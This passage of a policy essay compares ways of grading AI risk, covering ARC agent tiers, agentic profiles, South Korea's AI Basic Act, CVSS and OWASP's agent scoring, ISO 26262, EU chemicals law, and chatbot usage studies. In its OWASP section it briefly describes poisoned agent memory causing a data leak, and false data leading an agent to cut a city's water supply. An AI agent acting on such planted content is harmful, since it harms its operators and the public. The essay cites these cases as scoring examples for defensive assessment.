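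The framework left much of that work for later. The official announcement used the phrase "exploring risk grading methods", as translated in Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe the grading system as fairly high-level in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*. They also note that the framework isn't binding and that its drafters want each sector's regulators to adapt it. Ten days after the release, TC260 invited organisations to help write a formal standard on grading.

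TC260 published a draft of that standard on 15 July 2026. According to China Briefing's *China's Draft Standard on AI Application Security Classification*, an assessor first identifies an application's risks from its setting, task and capabilities, including its autonomy. Scale is no longer listed separately, though a large number of users could still raise the probability or severity of harm. The assessor then grades the risks by probability and severity on five levels, and the highest and strictest applicable standard determines the overall level. An application with four low risks and one major risk would presumably count as major.

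The standard would probably be voluntary, but China Briefing expects it to matter because Chinese regulators often use such standards to judge whether companies comply with binding laws. The publication advises companies to learn the grading rules early and design their products for a target tier. The choice of grading rule therefore affects which dangers companies have a reason to reduce.

The result also depends on what the graders count as harm. The draft's list of risks covers information and people's thinking as well as computer systems and the physical world. Sheehan and Singer identify control over politically sensitive content as the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far. Two countries could use the same five levels and method and still rank a chatbot and a driverless car in opposite orders.

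### Twelve scores in the ARC framework

A framework from July 2026 has a much more explicit rule for combining scores. Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, offer organisations a method for grading the agents they build. An assessor scores an agent as 1, 2 or 3 on twelve dimensions, which include these five:

| Dimension | Score of 1 | Score of 3 |
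|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person is involved in every action | Nobody oversees it in real time |
| Action authority | It can only read or advise | It can carry out transactions in full |
| Persistence | It has no memory | It has long-term memory |
| Reversibility | People can undo everything it does | Its effects are irreversible or set off others |
| Data sensitivity | It uses public or non-sensitive data | It uses regulated or highly valuable data |

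The other seven cover such things as how many people a failure could affect, how many computer systems the agent can reach and whether it controls other agents. The scores lead to one of three tiers:

- **Low:** every score is 1, and the average is below 1.5.
- **Medium:** the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5.
- **High:** at least one score is 3.

The assessor also places the agent on a separate five-level scale of autonomy. An agent at level 5, where people can only watch, is high-risk regardless of its other scores. Levels 3 and 4 can raise a borderline case from low to medium risk. Low-risk agents need only basic controls, such as documentation and activity logs, while high-risk agents need controls such as outside validation, continuous monitoring and reports to regulators, and perhaps board approval.

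A few combinations of scores show how the rule works, if the separate autonomy level doesn't change the tier:

| Scores | Total | Average | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve 1s | 12 | 1.00 | Low |
| Two 2s and ten 1s | 14 | 1.17 | Medium |
| One 3 and eleven 1s | 14 | 1.17 | High |
| Twelve 2s | 24 | 2.00 | Medium |
| Twelve 3s | 36 | 3.00 | High |

An agent that scores 3 on one dimension is in the same tier as an agent that scores 3 on all twelve, although their averages are 1.17 and 3.0. The first agent is also a tier above an agent that scores 2 on every dimension, which averages 2.0.

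Liu and colleagues keep the average because they believe it helps separate low from medium risk, but under their published rules it never changes the tier. If every score is 1, the average is also 1, so it always meets the requirement to be below 1.5. The average can reach 1.5 only if at least one score is 2 or 3, and that score already makes the agent medium or high risk.

The rule also puts almost every possible combination of scores in the top tier. Twelve dimensions with three possible scores each give 531,441 combinations, of which one is low, 4,095 are medium and the other 99.2 per cent are high. Real agents aren't spread evenly over the combinations, but of the seven typical agents that Liu and colleagues score as examples, four are high, three are medium and none is low.

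Suppose a cooking assistant remembers for years that its user dislikes coriander, and scores 1 on every other dimension. Its long-term memory alone puts it in the same high-risk tier as a driverless car, even though Liu and colleagues give a typical physical agent of that kind a 3 on autonomy, action authority, reversibility and the number of people a failure could affect.

A single disputed score can also decide the tier. One of the seven examples is an agent that makes purchases and payments for a company. Liu and colleagues give it 1 for action authority, the score for systems that only read or advise, and rate it medium overall. Their rubric gives 3 for full authority to carry out transactions, which seems to fit an agent that spends money better. Changing that one score to 3 would move the agent to the high tier.

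### What a composite grade hides

Liu and colleagues defend their rule by arguing that no number of low-risk properties should make up for a high-risk one. For example, a driverless car that can kill a pedestrian is no safer because it can't give orders to other software. Their physical agent scores 3 on four dimensions, 2 on three, and 1 on five, including control over other agents. Its average is only 1.92, so ranking by average would place it below an agent that scores 2 on everything.

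Another advantage of the highest score over the average is that it depends only on the order of the labels. If an assessor relabelled the three scores as 1, 2 and 5, the physical agent's average would rise to 2.58 and overtake that of the agent with twelve 2s, although neither agent had changed. Ranking by highest score would still put the same agent first.

A grade based on the highest score doesn't reflect any of the others. A company whose agent has twelve 3s could fix eleven of those problems and stay in the same tier. Companies therefore have much more reason to improve an agent that is one step away from a lower tier than one that is dangerous in many ways. The grade also counts a 3 as roughly the same on every dimension, so long-term memory can weigh as much as an action nobody can reverse.

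Cox's well-known critique, *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), describes similar problems in matrices like the one that misranked the two fuel leaks. Cox showed that a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, and that very different risks can get the same rating. Cox also concluded that the ratings can't be used to decide how to divide money between safety measures.

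Cox found that risk matrices can do worse than random guessing when severe harms are rare and mild ones are common. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain the argument with a matrix that classes frequency and severity as either high or low. A risk is high if both are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. Suppose frequency and severity each range from 0 to 1, values of 0.5 or more count as high, and the two always add up to 0.75.

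1. A frequent but mild risk has a frequency of 0.7 and a severity of 0.05. One factor is high, so the matrix rates it medium. Multiplying the two gives 0.035.
2. Another risk has a frequency of 0.4 and a severity of 0.35. Both factors are low, so the matrix rates it low. Multiplying them gives 0.14, four times as much.

With these figures, the matrix wrongly ranks every medium risk above every low risk. The medium risks are all 0.125 or less, while the low risks are all greater than 0.125.

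Vatanpour and colleagues checked how much this matters in practice, using Canadian data on twelve infections that blood transfusions can transmit. The worst infections were the rarest, but the matrix still ranked the real infections correctly. Errors appeared only when the researchers added hypothetical infections that fitted the same pattern. However, the low category covered a thousandfold range of risk, from 0.003 to 3 on their scale. They recommend using matrices to inform decisions but not to determine them, a milder conclusion than that of Krisper, who would abandon matrices.

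Across AI as a whole, more severe harms tend to be less frequent, which is the pattern that worried Cox. A recruitment tool may do moderate harm often, while a protein-design tool may do extreme harm very rarely. A risk matrix covering both would be more prone to error than one covering only recruitment tools.

ARC is harder to check than a matrix. Cox could show that a matrix was wrong by comparing its ratings with frequency times severity. Liu and colleagues don't define a quantity that their twelve scores are meant to estimate, so no comparable test could show that an agent was in the wrong tier. The tiers therefore have little support as a ranking of risk, though a company can still use them as a checklist and examine any score of 3 closely.

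### Agentic profiles

The alternative is to leave the scores uncombined. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, describe AI agents with a profile of four dimensions, each scored from 0 to 5:

- **Autonomy** is how far a system can act without outside direction or control. The levels are adapted from those for self-driving cars.
- **Efficacy** is how much a system can affect its surroundings, taking into account how much those surroundings matter.
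- **Goal complexity** is how difficult the goals are that a system can pursue, from a single direct aim to many subgoals that it has to balance and put in order.
- **Generality** is the range of tasks a system can do, from one game to everything a human mind can do.

The paper scores two narrow systems and two general ones. The narrow systems are AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and Waymo, a self-driving car. The general ones are ChatGPT-3.5, an early chatbot that could only reply in text, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model that could also use tools such as a browser.

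| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Waymo is more autonomous than Claude and can affect the world more directly, but Claude can do a wider range of tasks. To combine their scores into one grade, an assessor has to decide how much each difference counts, and the scores don't show which weighting is right. If the assessor adds the scores unweighted, Waymo gets 14 and Claude 13. If generality counts double, they tie at 16. If it counts triple, Claude leads by 19 to 18.

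Adding the scores would also be a mistake because how much autonomy matters depends on efficacy, and a sum counts the two separately. AlphaGo is more autonomous than ChatGPT-3.5, but its autonomy does no harm because it can only place stones on a Go board. The same autonomy would be worrying in a system that controlled a power station.

AlphaGo's scores also show that the profile describes agency, not risk. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel link efficacy most closely to the level of risk, but they call even their efficacy scores heuristics. None of the dimensions records whether a recruitment tool is biased or whether a chatbot can explain how to make a toxin. A regulator would have to add this information before using the profile as a guide to risk.

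A profile still combines some factors into a single score. The efficacy score comes from a table that combines how much a system can change its environment with whether that environment is simulated, physical, or one the system affects only through people. A system with limited powers in the physical world gets 3, and so does one with greater powers that works through people. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel accept that the weighting of the three environments may need to change from case to case. Any short profile requires some choices about how to combine factors, but four scores require fewer than one grade does.

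Separate scores make it easier to choose safeguards. A system with little autonomy may need only periodic reviews, while a highly autonomous one may need continuous monitoring and a way for people to take over. High efficacy calls for thorough safety measures before deployment. When a system has simple goals, testers can compare its output with its instructions, but complex goals may require researchers to examine the model's internal reasoning. Generality helps determine whether one sector's regulator can oversee the system alone. Under ARC's tiers, by contrast, a decision-support tool that only gives advice can be high-risk because it handles medical records. It then shares a tier with a driverless car, even though the two need very different safeguards.

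An agent's profile can also change while its underlying model stays the same, for instance when a developer gives the agent memory or access to other software. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel therefore recommend reassessing agents regularly in the settings where people use them.

### Separate tracks in South Korea

Legislators can apply the same idea by giving each dimension its own rules, as the EU does with systems and models. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026, and IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* divides it into three tracks. One covers transparency, mainly for AI-generated content. The other two, for high-impact and high-performance AI, are more relevant to whether a single scale can work.

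Under South Korea's AI Basic Act, whether a system counts as high-impact depends on its use. In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the category covers systems that could significantly affect life, safety or basic rights in ten listed areas, including energy, drinking water, medical devices, school assessment, and decisions about jobs and loans. The government can add areas by decree. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), companies responsible for such systems need a plan for protecting users, a way for people to intervene, and records of their safety work. They must also try to assess the effects on fundamental rights.

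Whether a system counts as high-performance AI depends mainly on its model, whose training must have taken at least 10²⁶ operations. DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* lists two other criteria, cutting-edge technology and a level of risk that could significantly affect users' safety and basic rights. The Korean news site Digital Today reports that a system must meet all the criteria before the safety duty applies. Companies may then have to manage risks throughout the system's life.

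In ARC, any one high score is enough for the top tier, so the tier fills up quickly. South Korea's rule requires a system to meet every test, so its category can easily be empty. *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that in January 2026 the government believed no existing model in Korea or abroad met the criteria.

The government also said that no domestic service counted as high-impact, because it limits that category to fully automated systems, though it named highly automated vehicles as a possible future case. A recruitment tool that leaves the final decision to a person would therefore fall outside the Korean rules, but the EU would still treat it as high-risk. Jie also reports a grace period of at least a year and fines of at most 30 million won (about $20,300), which apply only to companies that ignore an order to correct a problem.

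With separate tracks, officials never have to decide whether a loan-assessment tool is riskier than a very large model. A system can also belong to both categories, as the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out, and must then follow two sets of rules. This is a burden for the company but not a contradiction, because the rules deal with different dangers. A more serious weakness is that a dangerous system can fall outside both tracks, such as a small protein-design model that isn't used in a listed area.

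*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, questioned how Korea defined its regulatory tracks. It argued that training compute doesn't reliably predict risk and that legislators should drop it as a criterion. It proposed that the country's AI safety institute instead test models already in use in high-impact sectors. This would tie the rules more closely to real performance, but because the tests would come after release, they couldn't prevent harm that occurred before testing.

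*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul* (Park, 2026) focuses more on who has to protect whom. The original Act was meant to protect the people an AI system affects, but the science ministry's detailed rules shifted the aim towards protecting "users", including businesses that deploy AI. For a recruitment tool, the developer would then have to protect the employer, even though the employer controls how the tool operates and the applicant suffers if it is unfair. Park recommends separating the rules for underlying AI systems from those for the products and services built on them. A presidential council has already called for amendments to the Act.

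### Rules for the company

Another possible track covers the company that develops AI, regardless of what it releases. California and New York partly do this with revenue limits, but a company must also have trained a model above a compute threshold. A legislature could drop the compute requirement and regulate any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research.

Such a law would suit dangers that arise from how a company works. A developer's protection against theft affects every model on its servers, and weak monitoring can let an unreleased model do damage before anyone has graded it. Officials also wouldn't need a new threshold each time a more efficient method produced a capable model with less compute. They could examine the company's testing, security and decision-making once and follow up when these changed.

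Revenue and spending measure size, though, and a small company can be more reckless than a large one. Any spending limit high enough to exempt ordinary start-ups would also exempt a university laboratory with a dangerous biology model. Developers also can't control everything their customers do. Regulators would still need rules for a bank that uses a recruitment tool, so regulating developers can replace some of the rules for models but not the rules for uses. Regulating developers also gives the public no way to compare two products from the same company.

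### Which system to inspect first

A practical drawback of profiles and separate tracks is that they leave scores uncombined, so they don't rank systems in a single order. A regulator with one free inspection team needs such an order to decide where to send it.

Some pairs of systems can be ordered without deciding how to weight the dimensions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools scores higher than ChatGPT-3.5 on three of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's four dimensions and the same on the fourth, so no choice of weights can put ChatGPT-3.5 first. Three of the six possible pairs in their table of four systems have a clear order in this sense. The order depends on the weights for the other three pairs, which are Waymo and Claude, Waymo and ChatGPT-3.5, and AlphaGo and ChatGPT-3.5.

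For the remaining pairs, the order can depend on what the inspectors are looking for. A road-safety agency that wants to prevent injuries would start with Waymo, the system that can do the most in the physical world. An office that studies how faults spread from one industry to another would start with the general systems. These offices have different staff and don't need a common list, just as countries already inspect restaurants and lifts without ranking one against the other.

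A composite grade doesn't necessarily rank systems either. ARC puts four of its seven typical agents in the high tier and leaves them unranked. An inspector who ranked them by their number of 3s would be using information the grade discards, and would again be treating every 3 as equally serious. By that count, physical agents and autonomous software agents would tie with four each, followed by agents that use outside tools, with two, and decision-support tools, with one.

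An office that has to divide a single budget between driverless cars and chatbots still has to decide how much generality matters compared with physical power. With separate scores for each dimension, it has to make that decision openly, and a critic can check whether a different weighting would have sent the inspectors somewhere else.

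## Whether a system can be scored before its uses are known

Many of the scores in a profile or composite grade depend on how a system is deployed, such as how many people it reaches and who checks what it does. A developer that has just trained a general-purpose model knows few of these things. People who rank AI by use argue that a score at this stage is meaningless, because the same model could write a birthday poem or decide who gets a loan. People who rank AI by capability reply that waiting until the uses are known is too late, because a developer can't recall weights it has published, and the first person who asks a model for help making a toxin may succeed.

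The two sides disagree partly because one is discussing hazard, which an assessor can grade early, and the other is discussing risk, which also depends on exposure. But a regulator who has to assign a tier on the day of release still needs a substitute for the missing information about how the system will be used.

### Three rules for an unknown use

An assessor could score the use that the provider declares, the average use, or the worst use that anyone can reasonably foresee. Suppose a company releases a chatbot and declares that it is for homework and writing. Suppose also, generously, that assessors know what people will do with it and how much harm each use causes:

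| Use | Share of conversations | Expected harm per million conversations of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| Homework and writing | 90% | $500 |
| Health questions | 9.9% | $50,000 |
| Help with fraud | 0.1% | $2,000,000 |

The low tier ends at $1,000 per million conversations and the medium tier at $100,000. The three rules then give three different tiers:

- **Declared use:** $500, which is low.
- **Average use:** $450 from homework, $4,950 from health questions and $2,000 from fraud, or $7,400 in all, which is medium.
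- **Worst foreseeable use:** $2,000,000, which is high.

The rules also give the company different incentives. If it added a safeguard that prevented 99 per cent of the harm from fraud, that harm would fall to $20,000 per million conversations. Health questions would become the worst use, at $50,000, and the chatbot would drop from high to medium under the worst-use rule. The average would fall to $5,420 but stay medium, and the score for the declared use wouldn't change.

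A system's declared use is known from the first day, but the company chooses it. The European Commission's 2026 draft guidelines limit this freedom by treating a product marketed for almost anything as intended for high-risk uses too. In *General-purpose models and high-risk classification under the EU AI Act*, abeldantas defends this approach, arguing that companies already train chatbots to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, so they can block other uses as well.

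The average comes closest to the harm a system actually does. But nobody knows the shares before release, and a low average can hide a rare, severe use. In the example, fraud would have to make up nearly 5 per cent of all conversations before the average reached the high tier.

The worst-use rule accounts for rare misuse, but it puts almost every capable general-purpose model in the top tier, since each has some terrible use. The rating also depends on who predicts the uses. Ziosi and colleagues describe methods for anticipating misuse as immature, and report that most organisations don't list misuse scenarios systematically.

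*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared developers' warnings with reported incidents. It used 461,181 model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models, from the sharing site Hugging Face. Only 14 per cent had a section on risks, and most of those sections were unfilled templates. Developers who described risks focused on technical problems such as bias and model limitations. Malicious use and misinformation accounted for the largest share of incidents in a public database, but developers mentioned them much less often. The database relies on news reports, which probably favour dramatic cases, so its shares don't measure how common each harm is. Even so, a worst-use score based only on developers' own lists would miss many harmful uses.

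### A base score and a local score for software flaws

Computer security has had a similar problem for two decades. When a company discovers a flaw in its software, it has to tell customers how serious the flaw is without knowing where they run the software. Most of the industry rates flaws with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which the security association FIRST maintains.

CVSS describes a flaw with a set of metrics, some of which record how easily an attacker could exploit it, for example whether the attack works over a network or needs a user to click something. Others record the damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of data and systems. A formula turns the metrics into a base score from 0 to 10. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, this score should reflect a reasonable worst case in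 a setting without protections. "Reasonable" excludes far-fetched scenarios, so this approach is close to the worst-foreseeable-use rule.

Customers can then adjust the score for their own setting and for current threats. FIRST gives the example of a flaw that lets an attacker take complete control of a network device:

| Setting | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| No information about the setting | 9.3 | Critical |
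| Behind a firewall | 8.7 | High |
| Behind a firewall and a system that blocks known attacks | 7.7 | High |
| The same, on a device that runs only at certain times | 7.7 | High |

The last protection makes an attack harder, but the score stays the same. There are thousands of combinations of metrics and only 101 possible scores, so some different combinations get the same score.

FIRST (2023) specifies that the formula uses worst-case values for optional metrics that a customer leaves blank. For example, it scores a flaw as if attackers already had a working exploit, although only 3 to 5 per cent of published flaws have a known one. This default sensibly puts the burden of proof on the customer, who can get a lower score only by supplying information.

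Many organizations that use CVSS don't adjust its base score for their local setting. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023) surveyed 196 people who used CVSS, mostly version 3. According to their data file, *CVSS – Main Survey – Results*, 108 worked in places that mainly used the base score unadjusted, and only 51 reported adjusting it for the local setting. FIRST insists that the base score measures severity, not risk, but 110 respondents said their workplace used CVSS to assess risk.

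The survey also found that people applied different rules when using the same scoring system. When judging a flaw's impact, 121 respondents usually considered a realistic scenario, and only 65 considered the reasonable worst case that the instructions require. Assessors from the two groups could agree on every fact about a flaw and still publish different scores. Individual assessors were inconsistent too. When 59 of them rescored two of the same flaws nine months later, 68 per cent gave at least one a different severity rating.

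Security researchers have also tried to forecast what attackers will do. The Exploit Prediction Scoring System estimates the probability that someone will exploit a flaw within 30 days. Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals*, compared it with CVSS and two other systems on 600 flaws in Microsoft products. The four systems agreed very little. Fewer than a fifth of the flaws that the American cybersecurity agency CISA listed as exploited had received a forecast above 50 per cent before they were listed. CVSS tended to give the listed flaws high scores.

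That is a harsh test of a forecast, since exploitation is rare and even a 10 per cent probability could be a useful warning. Worst-case scores also catch dangerous flaws partly because they rate so many flaws as serious. But the result should worry anyone who hopes to predict how people will misuse a new chatbot. Security forecasters have data on many thousands of earlier flaws, while AI developers have far fewer releases to learn from.

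To give AI systems a base score, assessors would need an agreed list of abilities and tests to replace the CVSS metrics. Someone would also have to produce the local score. A hospital could do that for an AI system it buys, and a regulator could require it to. A member of the public who uses a chatbot at home has no security team to adjust the score, so the provider would have to do it from its own records.

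### OWASP's score for agents

CVSS describes ordinary software better than AI. *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) reports that version 3.1 has no direct way to represent an agent stuck in a loop of tool calls, or a flood of prompts that runs up the owner's bill. The paper describes version 4.0 as better suited to such systems.

OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, has built a scoring system for agents on top of version 4.0. Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*, dates the current draft to 19 March. It works as follows:

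1. The assessor gives a security flaw its CVSS base score.
2. The assessor scores the agent as 0, 0.5 or 1 on ten factors, such as whether it can act without human approval, how powerful its tools are and whether it keeps long-term memory.
3. The sum of the factors, divided by ten, determines how much of the gap between the base score and 10 to add. A multiplier shrinks this addition if nobody has yet shown how to exploit the flaw.
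4. The assessor multiplies the result by 1 if safeguards are weak, by 0.83 if they are partial and by 0.67 if they are strong.

In one of OWASP's examples, an employee plants false information in the database that a public-relations agent uses as its memory, and the agent leaks company data. The flaw has a base score of 5.8, which is medium. The agent's factors add up to 7.5, and the multiplier for a demonstrated exploit is 0.97. This adds (10 − 5.8) × (7.5 ÷ 10) × 0.97, or about 3.1, to the base score, for a total of 8.9, near the top of the high band. Strong safeguards would lower the total to 5.9, which is medium again.

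OWASP's method accounts for the agent's setting, which a base score misses. When the setting causes most of the score, OWASP advises the owner to restrict the agent instead of concentrating on the original flaw. But the method doesn't solve the problem of unknown uses, because most of its ten factors describe a particular deployment. If customers decide whether a person must approve an agent's actions, the company that sells the agent can't know what they will choose. It could only score the least restricted setting it allows.

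OWASP also treats the final number as the main result and makes reporting its parts optional. A customer who sees only 8.9 can't tell how much of the score came from the flaw and how much from a setting that might be very different from their own. Reporting both parts would preserve the most useful feature of CVSS.

The size of the reduction for safeguards is still little more than a guess. A flaw's score is multiplied by 0.67 if safeguards are strong, so even the worst possible flaw would score 6.7, which is medium. OWASP calls this multiplier provisional and plans to calibrate it with data from real deployments. It also warns that the scores only rank flaws, and that people shouldn't average them.

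The base score also limits the scoring system. In another example, false data leads an agent to shut down a city's water supply. The flaw that allows this gets a base score of only 6.9, while one that helps a criminal extort money from a chief executive gets 7.4. After the additions, the scores calculated from the published inputs are 9.2 for the water supply and 9.3 for the extortion. OWASP would treat both as equally critical, but the scores reflect damage to computer systems more than harm to people. An unfair recruitment tool with no security flaw wouldn't get a score.

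### Car parts designed for an imagined car

Carmakers' suppliers often develop a chip or an operating system before they know which car it will go into. Under ISO 26262, the main safety standard for electronics in road vehicles, engineers normally start from the whole vehicle. They rate each dangerous malfunction by how severe the injuries could be, how often the car is in a situation where it matters, and how well the driver could control it. These ratings determine the strictness of the safety requirements on a scale from A to D. A chip supplier can't do this analysis without knowing which car the chip is for.

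The standard lets the supplier develop the chip as a "safety element out of context":

1. The supplier assumes a use and a set of safety requirements. For example, it might assume that the chip will control brakes, and that a separate device in the car will restart it if it freezes.
2. It designs and tests the chip to meet those requirements at the strictness level it has assumed.
3. It writes the assumptions into a safety manual for the carmaker.
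4. The carmaker checks every assumption against the real car. If one is false, the carmaker has to change the car, ask for a different chip or show that the mismatch is harmless.

This is a more demanding version of the declared-use rule. The supplier still chooses the use, but its safety claim lapses if the buyer can't confirm the assumptions. An independent assessor may certify the chip, but the certificate covers only the assumed conditions.

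The method fails when an assumption gets lost or nobody checks it. The best-known case happened years before the standard existed. In 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up less than a minute after lift-off because engineers had reused navigation software from Ariane 4. The software worked as intended, but its designers had built it for Ariane 4's lower horizontal speed, and it couldn't handle Ariane 5's.

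ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a chip that freezes, but not the limits of a part that works as designed. A camera system with no fault may still mistake a white lorry for the sky. The car industry wrote a separate standard, ISO 21448, for this kind of failure, which is much closer to how language models fail.

For AI, the method would need assumptions that a buyer can check and that stay true. "The model has no access to the payment system" meets both conditions, because an engineer can verify it and block any change. "A trained person reviews every answer" is much weaker, because staff may stop reading carefully after seeing many correct answers. The provider would also have to freeze the model, or repeat the tests whenever it released an update.

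These conditions could hold for a company that builds a recruitment tool or a hospital records assistant on someone else's model. They don't hold for a public chatbot, where each user has the carmaker's role, because a student, for example, can't be expected to read a safety manual, let alone confirm that its assumptions are true.

### Hazard labels and exposure scenarios for chemicals

EU chemicals law divides the work between two regulations, of which the CLP Regulation covers hazard. A supplier classifies a substance by its own properties, such as whether it is flammable or causes cancer, and labels it accordingly. The label is the same whether the substance is in a drum in a locked store or an open bucket in a workshop.

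The REACH Regulation addresses exposure. A company that makes or imports at least ten tonnes of a substance a year must normally carry out a chemical safety assessment. If the substance is hazardous, the company also writes exposure scenarios, which describe how people can use it safely. A scenario for a solvent might cover spraying for up to four hours a day with a certain type of ventilation.

The company compares the exposure it predicts with a level it considers safe. If workers would breathe air containing 4 milligrams of the substance per cubic metre and the safe level is 10, the ratio is 0.4. A ratio below 1 counts as adequate control. The supplier sends the scenarios to its customers with the safety data sheet, and each customer checks whether its own use fits. A customer whose use doesn't fit can change its working methods, switch to another substance or ask the supplier to cover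 the use. In most cases, it can also carry out its own assessment.

A chemical gets one score before anyone knows its use and another for each use. Whoever introduces an unforeseen use takes on a duty. Article 25 of the AI Act similarly places duties on a customer who turns a system to a high-risk purpose, but the Act has no equivalent of the hazard label that a chemical carries whatever its use.

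The chemicals system depends on paperwork that is often poor. Suppliers have classified the hazards of the same substance differently under the same rules. In an enforcement project that the European Chemicals Agency reported on in 2024, inspectors found deficiencies in about a third of the safety data sheets they checked. Even when a sheet is accurate, a workshop may ignore it and leave the ventilation off.

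A version for AI would require a developer to publish a model's dangerous abilities, sorted into standard classes, and the conditions under which particular uses are acceptable. A bank that wanted to use the model outside those conditions would have to assess the new use itself. This would suit a scale for both narrow and general systems, because a narrow tool would have fewer uses to cover.

Classifying models by hazard, as chemicals are classified, would work only if different laboratories assigned the same model to the same class. Models are less stable than solvents, because new tools or further training can give them new abilities. Testers would have to classify each model with the best tools a buyer could plausibly add, and retest it as tools improved. Chemists can also set exposure limits for fumes, but most dangerous abilities have no known safe level. For example, nobody can say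 how many correct answers about a pathogen a model could safely give.

### What people turn out to do with chatbots

Providers of general-purpose systems can see what many of their customers do, which gives them one advantage over chemical suppliers. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published large studies of real conversations.

Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, analysed a sample of more than a million conversations from ChatGPT's consumer plans, dating from May 2024 to June 2025. Language models sorted the messages by topic so that no researcher had to read them. Practical guidance, looking for information and writing together made up nearly 80 per cent of use. Several of the smaller categories are more sensitive:

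| Topic | Share of messages |
|---|---|
| Tutoring or teaching | About 10% |
| Health, fitness, beauty or self-care | 5.7% |
| Relationships and personal reflection | 1.9% |

*Clio* (Tamkin and colleagues, 2024) describes an Anthropic method that starts without fixed categories. A model summarises each conversation and removes private details, and software then groups similar summaries and names the groups. In a million conversations with Claude, the largest group was building web and mobile applications, at over 10 per cent. The method also exposed a network of accounts producing spam to manipulate search results. Anthropic's later study, *How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship* (2025), classed 2.9 per cent of about 4.5 million conversations as emotional or personal, and fewer than 0.5 per cent as companionship or role play.

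These studies make it possible to apply the average-use rule, at least after release. They also show that one provider can't use another's average. Computer programming of all kinds made up only 4.2 per cent of messages in the ChatGPT study, while building applications alone had a much larger share in Anthropic's. Two chatbots with similar abilities could therefore have quite different average risks.

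A small share of users can still be many people. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users that July, so this would be roughly a million people a week. Their conversations would barely affect an average over all conversations, and this use wouldn't appear in the company's declared purpose. Yet it was foreseeable, and providers can now measure it.

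### What the logs leave out

Records of conversations reveal common uses far better than rare ones. If one conversation in a million involves a serious attempt to make a weapon, a random sample of a million conversations has a 37 per cent chance of containing none. Anthropic's method also discards small groups to protect privacy, so it would leave out a lone attacker.

Searching every conversation doesn't fully solve this. Suppose a provider scans a billion conversations, of which 1,000 are real attempts at misuse, with a classifier that catches 99 per cent of those attempts and wrongly flags 0.1 per cent of the other conversations. It would flag 990 real attempts and about a million innocent conversations, so only about one alert in a thousand would be real. Investigators could narrow down the alerts by looking for repeated behaviour, but the number of alerts would be almost useless for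 estimating how common the misuse was.

The published samples have other gaps. The ChatGPT study left out deleted conversations and business accounts, which a recruiter or a bank would be most likely to use. Its topics don't match the EU's list of high-risk uses, so a regulator can't tell from the study how often people used ChatGPT to rank job applicants. The logs also cover only the conversation, so a provider can see that someone asked about chest pain but not whether they then went to hospital.

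Evidence about use is scarcest for models with open weights, because anyone can run one on their own computer without the developer receiving a record of its use. Download counts show roughly how widely a model has spread, but not what people do with it. People who want to avoid monitoring also have a reason to choose these models, so conversations on monitored services are a poor guide to misuse elsewhere. Scores for open models must therefore rest mainly on the worst-use rule, even after release.

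### Before release and after

Before release, a developer can score what a model can do with good tools, how reliably it refuses dangerous requests and how well it performs in a few specified settings. These scores cover much of what matters for a narrow tool because the provider knows how it will be used, although Epic's sepsis tool shows that a system can still fail once it reaches real hospitals. For a general-purpose system, it becomes clear only after release how its use divides among different tasks, whom it affects and how carefully those people check its answers.

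A scale therefore needs at least two entries for each system, a worst-case score at release and a score for each important deployment. If assessors scored general-purpose models by their worst use and narrow tools by their declared use in one ranking, the general models would unfairly rank higher even where the actual harm was the same. The CVSS default is a reasonable way to connect the entries, since the worst-case score applies until someone provides evidence for a lower one. But the CVSS survey suggests that many deployers would never provide that evidence unless a law or a customer required it.

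Nobody has yet tested which of the three rules best predicts harm from AI. A study could have independent assessors score, say, 50 systems under all three rules before release and deposit the scores with a third party. The sample should include narrow tools, chatbots and models with open weights. After a year, researchers with access to providers' logs, deployers' records and complaints from affected people would estimate the harm each system had caused, without seeing the original scores. They could then check which rule's ranking of the systems was closest to their ranking by estimated harm.

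Such a study could answer this question for common harms like bad health advice, unfair rejections and fraud. It couldn't answer it for catastrophes, which are so rare that a year without one among 50 systems would be almost no evidence that a low score was right. For those, regulators have to rely on capability tests run before anyone knows who will use the model.

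## What specialised biological tools show about comparing narrow and general systems

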